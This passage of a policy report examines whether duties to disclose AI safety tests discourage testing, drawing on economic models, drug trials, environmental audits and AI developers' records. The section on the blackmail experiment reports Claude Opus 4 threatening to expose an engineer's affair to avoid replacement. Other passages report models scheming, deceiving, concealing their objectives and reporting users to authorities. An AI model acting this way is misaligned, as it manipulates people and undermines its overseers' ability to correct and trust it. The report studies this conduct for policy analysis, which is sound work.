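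Suppose inspectors find one in four hidden failures, and an AI developer they catch loses all its sales and pays a fine. Of every 100 developers, 30 publish a pass, 5 are caught and 65 stay silent, 30 of them with safe models. The public's estimate of the chance that a silent developer's model is safe therefore rises to 30/65, or about 0.46. The test is then worth about $28 million to a developer, minus a tenth of the fine.

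The cheaper half therefore stops testing once the fine exceeds about $77 million. Yet a developer that already had a failed test would go on hiding it until the fine reached about $138 million. Between those two figures the fine is large enough to end testing but too small to make anyone confess. Above $138 million developers would report honestly, so the test would be worthless to them again. (The inspectors here look for hidden results. In the main model of Dahm and colleagues they look for faults in the product and then find out whether the firm knew.)

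For most offences, an economist would recommend few inspections and the highest possible fine, because inspections cost money. Dahm and colleagues show that a smaller fine can be better for disclosure rules, and that it can be best to let some firms go unpunished for not disclosing. In their example, a single policy has to cover several markets, and strict enforcement would end testing altogether in one of them. But they report that enforcement often improves welfare in the cases they tried.

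The fines in the American state laws are much too small to deter safety testing on their own. If these laws reduce testing, it will be because developers fear how customers, officials or courts would respond to the results.

### Which assumptions fit frontier developers

The example assumed that the public would give untested models the benefit of the doubt. Suppose instead that the public put the probability that an untested model is safe at 0.3, while developers still expected to pass the test 60 per cent of the time. Under mandatory disclosure, the test would then be worth 60 − 30 = $30 million, and the half of developers with lower testing costs would test. They would do so at any public estimate below 0.4.

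This is closer to the leading developers' situation. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all voluntarily committed to testing, according to a California State Senate press release, and their safety frameworks name the dangers they will test for. If one of them released a model without any results on hacking or biological weapons, customers and journalists would suspect that the results were bad. But they would not notice that a test was missing if nobody had thought of it before, so a disclosure duty is more likely to discourage new kinds of test than established ones.

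The models also mostly assume that a firm starts out knowing no more than the public. But a frontier developer has watched its model during training, tested earlier models and let employees use the new one for weeks. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if firms have such knowledge, buyers should think worse of those that choose not to test.

Wong and colleagues also show that the best policy reverses when a firm already knows the truth but needs evidence to convince others. Government should then require the firm to reveal both its efforts and its findings. A firm with good practices will investigate thoroughly because the evidence will favour it. A firm with bad practices would expose itself by doing the same, so the public can tell the two apart by how thoroughly they investigate. AI developers fall somewhere between knowing the truth and not knowing it. They probably have a good idea of how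 well a new model can write code that breaks into networks, but much less idea of whether it would deceive them in a situation that has not yet arisen.

More importantly, these examples leave out every benefit of a test except persuading buyers. Suppose that finding a fault before launch saves the developer F million dollars, perhaps by avoiding a recall. The test is then worth 0.4F million dollars under mandatory disclosure, which exceeds $20 million when F is above 50. If the developer can instead repair the fault for R million dollars and prove that the model is safe, the test is worth 100 − 0.4R − 60, or 40 − 0.4R, million dollars. The half of developers with lower testing costs will test as long as a repair costs less than $50 million.

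Frontier developers find many faults early and repair them. They need tests to decide what to train next, and they advertise some of the results. A weakness that others discover after launch can also be very expensive, as Anthropic learned in June. If a model earned $30 million a day, an 18-day shutdown like Anthropic's would cost $540 million, and a test with a 5 per cent chance of preventing it would be worth $27 million. A disclosure duty would have to be very burdensome to discourage tests like these. It is more likely to discourage tests for faults that are hard to repair. A developer can add a filter when it discovers a jailbreak, but may have no reliable remedy if it finds that a model behaves well only when observed.

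Officials may also respond to a disclosed failure, for example by delaying the launch. If their response costs the developer a further L million dollars, the test is worth 0.4(F − L). With F at 80 and L at 10, it is worth $28 million, and only the half of developers with lower testing costs test. If L rises to 40, it is worth $16 million, and no developer tests. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made L very large, because it would have barred the release of models that failed defined safety tests, according to Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026). Such a rule needs to be paired with a duty to test, because otherwise developers could avoid failing by not testing.

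Customers may care much less than officials about a model's dangers. Suppose that a model known to be dangerous still earned $50 million, because its customers would not be the victims. The test would be worth only about $17 million even under voluntary disclosure, and nobody would run it under either rule. Some dangerous abilities may even attract customers, since security firms want a model that is good at finding flaws. In such cases a disclosure duty does little to reduce testing, because developers test for engineering reasons or because they fear accidents, lawsuits or government, rather than to reassure buyers.

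Competitors also read disclosures. *Disclosure depends on who listens* (Schulte and Friehe, 2025) considers this audience, and *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models laboratories that withhold warnings because a warning can reveal how far their research has advanced.

Finally, a developer can choose a weak test instead of a thorough one. Suppose a cheap, weak test passes every safe model and half of the unsafe ones, so that 80 per cent of models pass. If the public understands this, it believes that a model that passed has a 75 per cent chance of being safe. The developer then earns 0.8 × 75 = $60 million on average, the same as without a test, so the test is worth nothing under mandatory disclosure. If the public instead assumes that every model that passes is safe, the developer earns 0.8 × 100 = $80 million, so the weak test is worth $20 million while the thorough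 one is still worth nothing. A duty to publish results but not test conditions could therefore lead developers to run as many tests as before but learn less from them.

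## Evidence from other industries

Economic theory shows that a disclosure duty can reduce testing, but not how often it does. The ideal evidence would come from an industry where the law on disclosure changed on a known date, where someone counted the tests before and after, and where similar firms were not affected. No industry meets all three conditions. Drug development comes closest, because databases record when companies start and stop their trials.

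### Clinical trials

A new drug usually goes through three phases of trials on people. Phase 1 mainly checks its safety in a few volunteers, phase 2 looks for signs that it works, and phase 3 tests it on many patients. Before 2007, outsiders could often learn that a trial had begun or stopped, but a company whose drug failed could keep the details to itself. In 2007, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act required companies to publish the designs and results of most trials after phase 1, including failed ones.

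Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, followed 6,537 drug projects at 1,056 companies from 2002 to 2012. They compared diseases in which companies ran almost all the trials with diseases in which universities and hospitals ran many of them. Since 2004, medical journals had required researchers to register their trials, so academic results were already fairly public. The law therefore revealed most about the diseases in which companies ran almost all the trials.

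After the law, companies started fewer projects in those diseases and suspended more. Where the share of company-run trials was 20 percentage points higher, companies started about 6.5 per cent fewer phase 2 and 3 projects. The share of their projects that they suspended each year, which averaged 11 per cent, was also about half a percentage point higher.

Hsu and colleagues think this happened because companies were learning from each other, although it looks like support for the deterrence claim. Most drug projects fail, so most of the results published under the law were failures, and a company that read about a competitor's failure had reason to doubt its own similar drug. Before the law, companies were less likely to drop a project after competitors had dropped theirs. After it, they tended to drop theirs too, especially if they had made little progress. Fear of publishing their own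 failures would not explain that change.

The main weakness is the timing, because suspensions were already rising before 2007 and a financial crisis began soon after the law passed. The result holds in checks that account for the crisis and for a moderate earlier trend, but some doubt remains. There is also evidence that a change in the reporting rules was followed by more trials, mostly of existing drugs.

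Many sponsors at first ignored the duty to report trial results. Jennifer Kao examined more than 147,000 phase 2 and 3 trials and found that sponsors had reported results within two years for only 30 per cent of them, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Companies disclosed results less often than public sponsors. In 2017 a new federal rule clarified and widened the duty.

Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, found that the share of unsuccessful phase 2 trials with results published within two years rose from 60 to 75 per cent after the disclosure rule. But companies also slowed down. The median phase 2 trial took about 900 days instead of 700, and the share of phase 1 trials that companies followed with another trial within a year fell from nearly 70 per cent to less than half.

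Waiting can be profitable when competitors have to publish their results. Suppose a trial costs $200 million and has a 30 per cent chance of producing a drug worth $1 billion. Running it now has an expected profit of $100 million. If a competitor is already testing a nearly identical drug, the company can wait and pay for its own trial only if the competitor succeeds. Waiting then has an expected profit of 0.3 × $800 million, or $240 million, before subtracting losses from the delay and the competitor's head start.

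Cunningham and colleagues found some direct evidence that companies waited for the results of related trials. After 2017, companies were less likely to start a phase 2 trial when many such trials had finished but not yet reported. But most of their figures only compare the years before and after the rule, so rising costs or new trial methods could explain part of the slowdown.

AI developers might wait for each other's safety tests in the same way. If a competitor has to publish how well its model can attack computer networks, a developer with a similar model could rely on that result instead of paying for its own test. It would then test less even if it did not fear a bad result. This would save money, but could leave a danger undiscovered if the two models behaved differently.

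Drug trials are less useful for judging whether fear of bad results discourages testing. A company cannot sell a new drug without trials, whereas an AI developer in the United States can usually skip a test and still sell the model.

The effect on patients is also uncertain. Hsu and colleagues found fewer reports of serious side effects for drugs that the more affected companies began developing after the 2007 law. *Consequences of Disclosing Clinical Trial Results* instead found more complaints to the Food and Drug Administration about affected companies, and more recalls. Both findings could be true, because complaints may rise when doctors and patients know more about what to look for.

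### Environmental audits

In an environmental audit, a company checks its own plants for breaches of pollution law. In the 1990s, American companies argued that regulators and plaintiffs could use honest audits as evidence against them. More than 20 states responded with laws that kept audit findings confidential (privilege) or waived penalties for violations that a company found and reported (immunity). These laws reduced companies' legal exposure in the hope that they would audit more, whereas AI disclosure laws would increase exposure and might discourage testing.

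The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed the state laws but partly agreed with the reasoning behind them. In its auditing policy, EPA accepted that routine requests for audit reports could reduce "both the quantity and the quality of audits", so it did not routinely ask for them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Environmental Audits*, which supports the state laws, reports that many regulated firms said the lack of protection had limited the number and scope of their audits.

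The best measurement comes from the National Conference of State Legislatures, which surveyed environmental managers at 988 factories. Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*, report how many factories carried out audits under each kind of rule. (A "policy" here is an agency's promise of leniency, without a statute.)

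| Rule in the factory's state | Auditing four years earlier | Auditing at the time of the survey | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege or immunity law | 74% | 78% | +4 |
| Policy only | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Neither | 73% | 80% | +7 |

Audits increased most slowly in the states with protective laws, although the differences were not statistically significant. If fear of exposure had been holding back many audits, they should have increased fastest there. Protection did not seem to affect candour either. Between 28 and 29 per cent of auditing factories in each group had ever reported a violation that an audit found.

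The survey can rule out a large effect but not a small one. If the three groups were equal in size, chance could easily produce a gap of about six percentage points between two of them. Only 41 per cent of the factories approached took part, and managers gave the earlier figures from memory. Stoner and Miller worked for the EPA, which paid for the survey but did not write the questions.

About 22 per cent of factories in states with protective laws did not audit. Managers at 47 per cent of these factories said that a very important reason was concern that regulators might use the findings against them. So at roughly one in ten factories in those states, the legal privilege had evidently not reassured managers.

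About 90 per cent of factories said that finding problems before an inspector did was a very important reason to audit, as was measuring their own compliance. Khanna and Widyawati (2011), in *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, reached a similar conclusion from data on companies in the S&P 500 share index. Past inspections and the threat of paying to clean up contaminated sites were associated with more auditing, while state privilege and immunity laws had no significant effect. Factories in states with privilege laws also complied less well with air pollution law. S&P 500 companies are large and visible, so the findings may not apply to small ones.

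*Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) is the main evidence on the other side. Guerrero and Innes compared toxic pollution by industry and state from 1989 to 2003. Privilege and limited immunity were associated with less pollution, which they attribute to more auditing. Sweeping immunity was associated with more pollution, because companies had less to fear from a violation. But they inferred the increase in auditing from the lower pollution and did not count audits. Their results are compatible with a small effect that the factory survey missed.

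The prospect of inspection may persuade firms to run tests they have illegally skipped. Stoner and Miller report that most rock-crushing businesses in Missouri had not done the emissions tests that federal law required. The EPA gave them three months to come forward, run the tests and pay a reduced penalty, and 45 companies did so for 70 plants. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have tested anyway.

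### Chemical makers and substantial risks

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires companies that make, import, process or distribute a chemical to tell the EPA immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that it presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. This is almost purely a duty to disclose, and it depends entirely on what the company knows.

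Supporters of the US Toxic Substances Control Act had hoped that new laboratory methods would let the government screen chemicals for their ability to cause cancer. Creager's *To Test or Not to Test* recounts that the final statute required no new testing of commercial chemicals, and that companies then claimed confidentiality to keep health data from the public. EPA could order tests, but by 1991 it had received results on only 22 chemicals, according to GAO, the auditing office of Congress.

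Before a company makes a new chemical, it must also notify EPA and hand over any toxicity data it has, but it does not have to generate new data. In the early years, about half of these notices contained no toxicity data.

We would expect that if the deterrence claim were true, but also if companies simply saved money on tests that nobody required. Separating the two explanations would require data on how much companies tested before 1976, or how much similar companies tested without the duty, and neither count is available.

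The duty did not end testing. EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* counts 25,222 initial notices between January 1977 and December 2025, and estimates that about 35 companies now send a total of 552 a year. Many companies told the agency that a troubling result had led them to change their products, warn workers or start further studies. Large and medium-sized companies send nearly all the notices, mainly because they can afford toxicity tests.

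The evidence is better that penalties discouraged companies from looking at results they already had. By 1990 some companies were complaining that high fines for late reports gave them good reason not to search their old files. EPA denied that it had changed the rules but offered a settlement. Under its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), a company that searched its files would pay $15,000 for each unreported study involving effects in people and $6,000 for any other. The total was capped at $1 million, so a company with 500 unreported animal studies would pay $1 million instead of $3 million.

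By 1996 EPA had reached settlements with 123 companies. They may have searched for old studies because the settlement limited the cost, or because EPA had promised to pursue companies that did not take part. Companies also had an interest in complaining about fines. The studies were already complete, so the episode concerns firms' willingness to find and report old results, not to run new tests.

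### Lenders' tests of their own discrimination

American law bars lenders from treating applicants differently because of race, sex or certain other characteristics. A bank can check its own conduct by sending pairs of testers who are alike except for race to ask about a loan. If staff offer the white tester better terms, the bank has found a problem but also created evidence for a lawsuit against itself.

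Congress addressed this in 1996 by making the results of such self-tests privileged, so that regulators and plaintiffs cannot normally obtain them. The privilege covers tests that create new information, such as paired visits, but not a bank's analysis of its existing loan files. To keep the privilege, the bank must take corrective action if the test shows that a violation probably occurred, and it must not publish the results or use them to defend itself.

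Congress took the deterrence claim seriously here, but that is not evidence that the claim is true. Nobody appears to have published a count of lenders' self-tests before and after 1996, and the privilege makes such a count difficult to compile. Regulators could also still look for discrimination in loan records after the change, so a bank that discriminated could be caught even if it avoided testing.

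### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to software that scores or screens job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for race and sex bias every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, but the law does not stop employers from using a tool that falls below it.

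Very few employers published audits. Two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found published results from only five companies. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators then checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their software is covered, and outsiders cannot see how they use it. An employer with no audit online might not use such a tool, may have decided that the tool plays too small a part in its decisions for the law to apply, or may have commissioned an audit and withheld an embarrassing result. Nobody counted bias audits before the law, so the figures cannot show whether it increased or reduced the number of audits.

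Because enforcement was weak, companies risked little by not publishing their results. The law's fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, whereas a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the Comptroller's report called enforcement "ineffective". City officials had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same group, according to the website AI Audits USA.

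The audits that were published reached few of the job seekers they were meant for. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concludes that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use them. Employers therefore had little to gain from publishing a good result, which removed one of the main commercial reasons for testing.

The most useful lesson for AI legislation concerns when the duty applies. Local Law 144 requires employers to test as well as disclose, so in principle they cannot skip testing to avoid publishing. In practice, an employer can avoid both by deciding that the law does not apply. The state laws on frontier models leave less room for this because their thresholds are numerical.

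### Meta's internal research

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had no duty to publish its research on how its products affect users. Its case involves leaks and lawsuits, but it may show what a company does when unfavourable findings become public.

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee of Facebook (now Meta), gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and regulators. According to one slide from the company's own research, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure applied only to girls who already had such problems. States and families later cited internal research in lawsuits against the company. In October 2021 the New York Times reported that Facebook had closed some internal discussion groups on safety to most of its employees.

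In September 2025, current and former employees told Congress that, after the leak, Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in that part of the business since the start of 2022.

Plaintiffs also allege that Meta ended a project after finding that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious. Meta says the study's method was flawed. Meta ended the project in 2020, before the Haugen leak, so the leak cannot have been the reason.

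Even if the employees' account is accurate, it does not show how much research Meta gave up. The total of 180 studies does not show this either, because a company could approve many harmless studies and reject the few that might produce damaging results. The number of studies before 2021 and a list of rejected proposals would help in estimating the loss, and lawsuits may eventually reveal some of this information.

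The case suggests that a company can fear its own findings even without a disclosure law. An AI developer already knows that an employee might leak a test result or a court might order its release. The effect of a disclosure duty on testing therefore depends on how much more likely it makes publication, and that increase may be small for a result that many employees have seen. The duty would also apply to competitors, whereas the leak exposed only Meta.

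### When publication improved conduct

After a toxic gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, Congress passed a law in 1986 on emergency planning and the public's right to know about chemicals. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* describes how the law led to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the toxic chemicals that American factories release. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half in about a decade, though other rules and changes in industry contributed.

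The US Toxics Release Inventory does not require factories to measure their emissions, but a factory without measurements must report a reasonable estimate. This stops factories from avoiding disclosure by not measuring, which would be the easiest way, but it makes the reports somewhat less accurate. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, found that air monitors did not always show the large reductions that companies had reported.

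Wong and colleagues cite research in which firms that had to disclose their harmful effects later reduced them. But they also cite experiments on consumer choice that support the worry that a duty to disclose deters firms from measuring those effects. The experiments test one step in that argument, how buyers respond to information, but not whether companies cancel tests.

Restaurants cannot opt out of hygiene testing, because public inspectors do it. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a grade of A, B or C from their latest hygiene inspection. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that inspection scores rose and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent compared with the rest of California.

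The finding about illness has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, 2019) used better data and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before grading began. Illness then also fell in neighbouring counties, which had not changed their grading. The higher hygiene scores are ambiguous too, because restaurants may have become cleaner or inspectors may have become reluctant to give a B.

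### Which cases resemble AI

| Case | Who decided whether to test | Who saw the result | What a bad result could cost the firm | Effect on testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | The company, but it could not sell a new drug without them | The public | The investment, and useful information for competitors | Slower trials and perhaps fewer |
| Environmental audits | The company | The company; sometimes regulators and courts | Fines and lawsuits | No clear gain from legal protection |
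| Chemical risks | Usually the company | EPA, then the public unless confidential | New regulation and lawsuits | Unknown |
| Lenders' self-tests | The lender | The lender, if it kept the privilege | Lawsuits and penalties if it lost the privilege | Unknown |
| Hiring audits | The law, but employers judged whether it applied | The public | Lawsuits | Unknown; few published audits |
| Meta's research | The company | Employees, then the public through leaks and courts | Lawsuits and political pressure | Disputed |
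| Toxic emissions | The law required at least an estimate | The public | Bad publicity | No choice about reporting, but no new measurements required |
| Restaurant hygiene | Public inspectors | Customers | Lost sales | No choice for the restaurant |

The duty on chemical makers most resembles the American state laws on frontier models. Under both, the company largely decides which dangers to investigate, can sell the product without running any particular test, and must reveal certain bad results. The state laws are somewhat stricter because a large developer must also follow its own safety framework. European rules are closer to those for clinical trials because they require testing.

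For chemicals, there is no usable count of tests before and after the duty. The best counts come from environmental audits, and they suggest that fear of disclosure keeps few firms from checking for problems that an inspector could find anyway. This is probably a fair guide to tests for hacking ability, because government testers and customers can repeat those tests once they have access to a model.

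It is a poorer guide to experiments that only the developer can run, such as a test for deception during training. An inspector is unlikely to discover that behaviour independently, so a developer that does not look for it is more likely to avoid ever having to report it. Meta is the closest comparison for such experiments, and the evidence there is mostly allegation and denial.

Another difference is that an environmental audit may reveal that the company has already broken the law, whereas training a model that can break into networks is not generally illegal. An AI developer therefore has less reason to fear an immediate fine, but it may have much more revenue at stake if officials delay the launch. We can infer little from the factories' experience about the effect of a penalty that large.

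It also matters who runs the test. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. Nearly all had specific standards, and all gave auditors some access to confidential information. Outside examiners of AI have struggled to get such access, so AI developers keep more control over what anyone learns about their products than restaurants do, and more than drug companies have had since 2007.

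## What AI developers have done when findings were unfavourable

AI developers hold most of the evidence about their own testing, so outsiders have to judge the claim that disclosure rules discourage testing largely from what the companies publish. A developer that dislikes its results can run fewer tests, withhold more of the results or describe them more vaguely. All three leave the public knowing less, but only the first fits the claim.

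| Response | What would show it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Running fewer tests | Plans, budgets and computing logs for tests that the developer dropped | A launch date left no time, or an old test had become too easy |
| Publishing fewer results | A comparison of internal and published results by a court, a leaker or an outside examiner | The result was minor, or would have helped attackers or competitors |
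| Publishing in vaguer terms | Two accounts of similar tests, the later one with fewer scores, thresholds or details of method | Security, or an attempt to write for general readers |

### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a 120-page system card. In one test described in the card, the company gave the model access to a fictional firm's emails, which showed that a newer system would replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. When testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences, it often threatened to expose the affair unless it stayed in service. Goldman (2025) explains in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* that Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model had to choose between accepting shutdown and manipulating someone.

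Headlines about scheming and blackmail followed. Users were also angry about the card's finding that the model sometimes reported apparent wrongdoing to the authorities or the press when testers gave it unusual freedom. VentureBeat wrote that the episode made users distrust both the model and the company.

Goldman asked whether the backlash would make other developers less open. She noted that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and that Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. Both cases date from March and April, before the blackmail story, so the story could not have caused them.

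Anthropic continued testing and publishing the results. A month later it released a wider study of 16 models from several developers, some of which resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of trials (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). It also published the method so that others could repeat the experiment (FOX 10 Phoenix, *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*). The company then changed Claude and tested it again, and the model no longer attempted blackmail, according to CBS News. In May 2026 Anthropic published an account of the cause and the fix, according to Fortune (2026).

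The wider study was commercially useful to Anthropic because it showed that competitors' models behaved just as badly. A developer whose model was the only one to fail would have had less reason to continue.

The criticism became more political over time. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). About a year after the experiment, Sacks called it "irresponsible" in a television interview. He said the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times to get the result, and that nobody had seen such behaviour outside tests (Fox Business, *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*).

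*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, replies that such a test is meant to show whether a model can behave this way and what triggers it, not how the model usually behaves. That is a good defence of running the test, but Sacks has a point about how to report it, since a reader who knows only the blackmail rate will overestimate the danger in ordinary use. The essay suggests measuring how long it takes people to provoke the behaviour, which would give readers some idea of how likely it is.

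No developer has publicly said that the coverage or Sacks's remarks led it to drop a test. A company that fears this kind of reaction can also avoid it without testing less. Anthropic published the experiment voluntarily, before any American law required developers to disclose safety results, and could have kept the results private.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

A company can less easily avoid a government investigation by keeping quiet. On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the safety of their products (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, asking for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents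 from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

These demands are a better test of the deterrence claim than the blackmail coverage, because investigators can obtain results that a developer never published. A bad result can therefore hurt a company that meant to keep it private, and the company can only be sure of avoiding this if it doesn't run the test.

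Published claims carry a separate risk because the FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers. Brinsa (2026) argues in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that system cards and incident logs are starting to look like evidence. Suppose Harrow, the imaginary developer, writes in its system card that its safeguards stop customers from planning network attacks, while its files describe a way past them. Investigators could use the files to show that the card was misleading. This risk, like the state laws against misleading statements, gives Harrow a reason to claim less, but Harrow could also avoid the problem by never looking for the weakness.

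Walker reports that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI revealed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so that disclosure cannot have started it. Later disclosures may have affected which companies the agency approached first. In late October, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both reported incidents, were the only AI companies known to have received demands for documents, although the FTC said more would follow.

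The agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). A spokesperson said that people at other companies had received similar demands. Anthropic's quarrel with the administration may be another reason for the attention. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the government's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, a month after the California court had ruled for Anthropic. The company has asked for a rehearing.

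Neither company has publicly said that the investigation changed its testing. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). In the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. It also warned that its position on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It is too early to expect much evidence, since a developer that decided in October to cancel a line of research might not release another major model for months.

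In the same prospectus, Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result" (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company selling shares can be liable to investors for leaving out or misstating an important risk, so it has a strong reason to include bad news.

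As part of the investigation, the FTC also planned to request information from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which cites CBS News. If METR has to hand over what developers showed it in confidence, developers may share less with it in future.

### Research that stays inside the companies

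The evidence that developers withhold safety research is stronger than the evidence that they avoid doing it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month wait before researchers could publish "strategic" papers on generative AI, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues to approve a paper. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might make its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models. They said it was also wary of papers that might help competitors, which is a motive unrelated to fear of bad results.

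Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, said in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. A former policy researcher there has said that approval to publish became harder to get over several years, especially for papers that identified a problem without offering a solution. Researchers at Anthropic have described more freedom to publish, though teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it up. These accounts are few and mostly anonymous. Much unpublished research is probably minor, or was done by people too busy to write it up.

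The companies did all this research when they were free to keep the results private. If disclosure rules deter testing, developers would do plenty of it under those conditions and less once the law forced them to publish. The unpublished research is therefore as consistent with the deterrence claim as with the opposite view, that developers test because they need the answers.

FAR AI, a non-profit research organisation, has looked at what the companies leave out of their published tests. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that a developer should test each model twice. A test of a version that does not refuse requests estimates what someone could do with stolen weights or a successful jailbreak. A test of the version on sale shows whether its safeguards work. Their review of published reports found that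 companies rarely provided both:

- OpenAI published detailed results with and without safeguards for its o1 model.
- Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without defining the term, and gave no results for the versions on sale.
- Google reported only on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards in place.
- Meta wrote one sentence about weapons risks from Llama 3.1, which did not make clear which version it had tested.
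- Alibaba published a basic check of whether its model refused harmful requests, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation.

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues tested four models to show why it matters to measure both a model's knowledge and its compliance with dangerous requests. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough for the models to answer. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70 and 75 per cent on the questions, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15 per cent. The two models would have seemed equally risky from their knowledge scores alone.

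Bowen and colleagues conclude that companies seldom evaluate both versions, but their review covers only what companies published. Google may have tested Gemini 1.5 without safeguards and kept the results private, or may never have run the test. These are different responses to bad news, but the published record doesn't show which occurred.

### Possible cuts in testing

In 2025 the Financial Times found that OpenAI had given testers "just a few days" for evaluations that once took weeks or months, according to EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*. Testers probably find fewer problems when they have less time. The obvious explanation is competition to release models quickly, and no American law at the time required OpenAI to publish what the testers found.

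The case that looks most like deterrence also involves Claude Opus 4. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, to test an early version of the model. Apollo advised against deploying that version because it schemed and deceived so often. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* thought it strange that Anthropic did not then hire Apollo to test the final version. But Anthropic published Apollo's advice in its system card, which a company trying to avoid bad news would be unlikely to do. Anthropic may have thought its own assessment of the final model was enough, or had no time for another outside test.

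A developer can also benefit from not having a test at all. In the February 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI defended itself by saying that certain safeguards applied only to models capable of working on their own for long periods. It also said that it had no robust way to measure that ability, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. On that reading, the company did not need the safeguards as long as it could not measure the ability. Nobody has shown that OpenAI put off developing the measurement for this reason, and long-running autonomy is hard to test. But the case shows that a framework can discourage testing through what it requires of the developer after a result, even if nobody publishes the result.

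### Weaker promises

The best measurement of whether developers' publications have become vaguer covers safety frameworks, not test results. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) followed 710 commitments through 12 revisions of developers' frameworks and found that 75 per cent of the changes traced weakened or removed a commitment. Zhu then compared each important change with the developer's own explanation of the revision. In 64 per cent of cases, the explanation did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30 per cent if a bare mention of the subject counts as disclosure.

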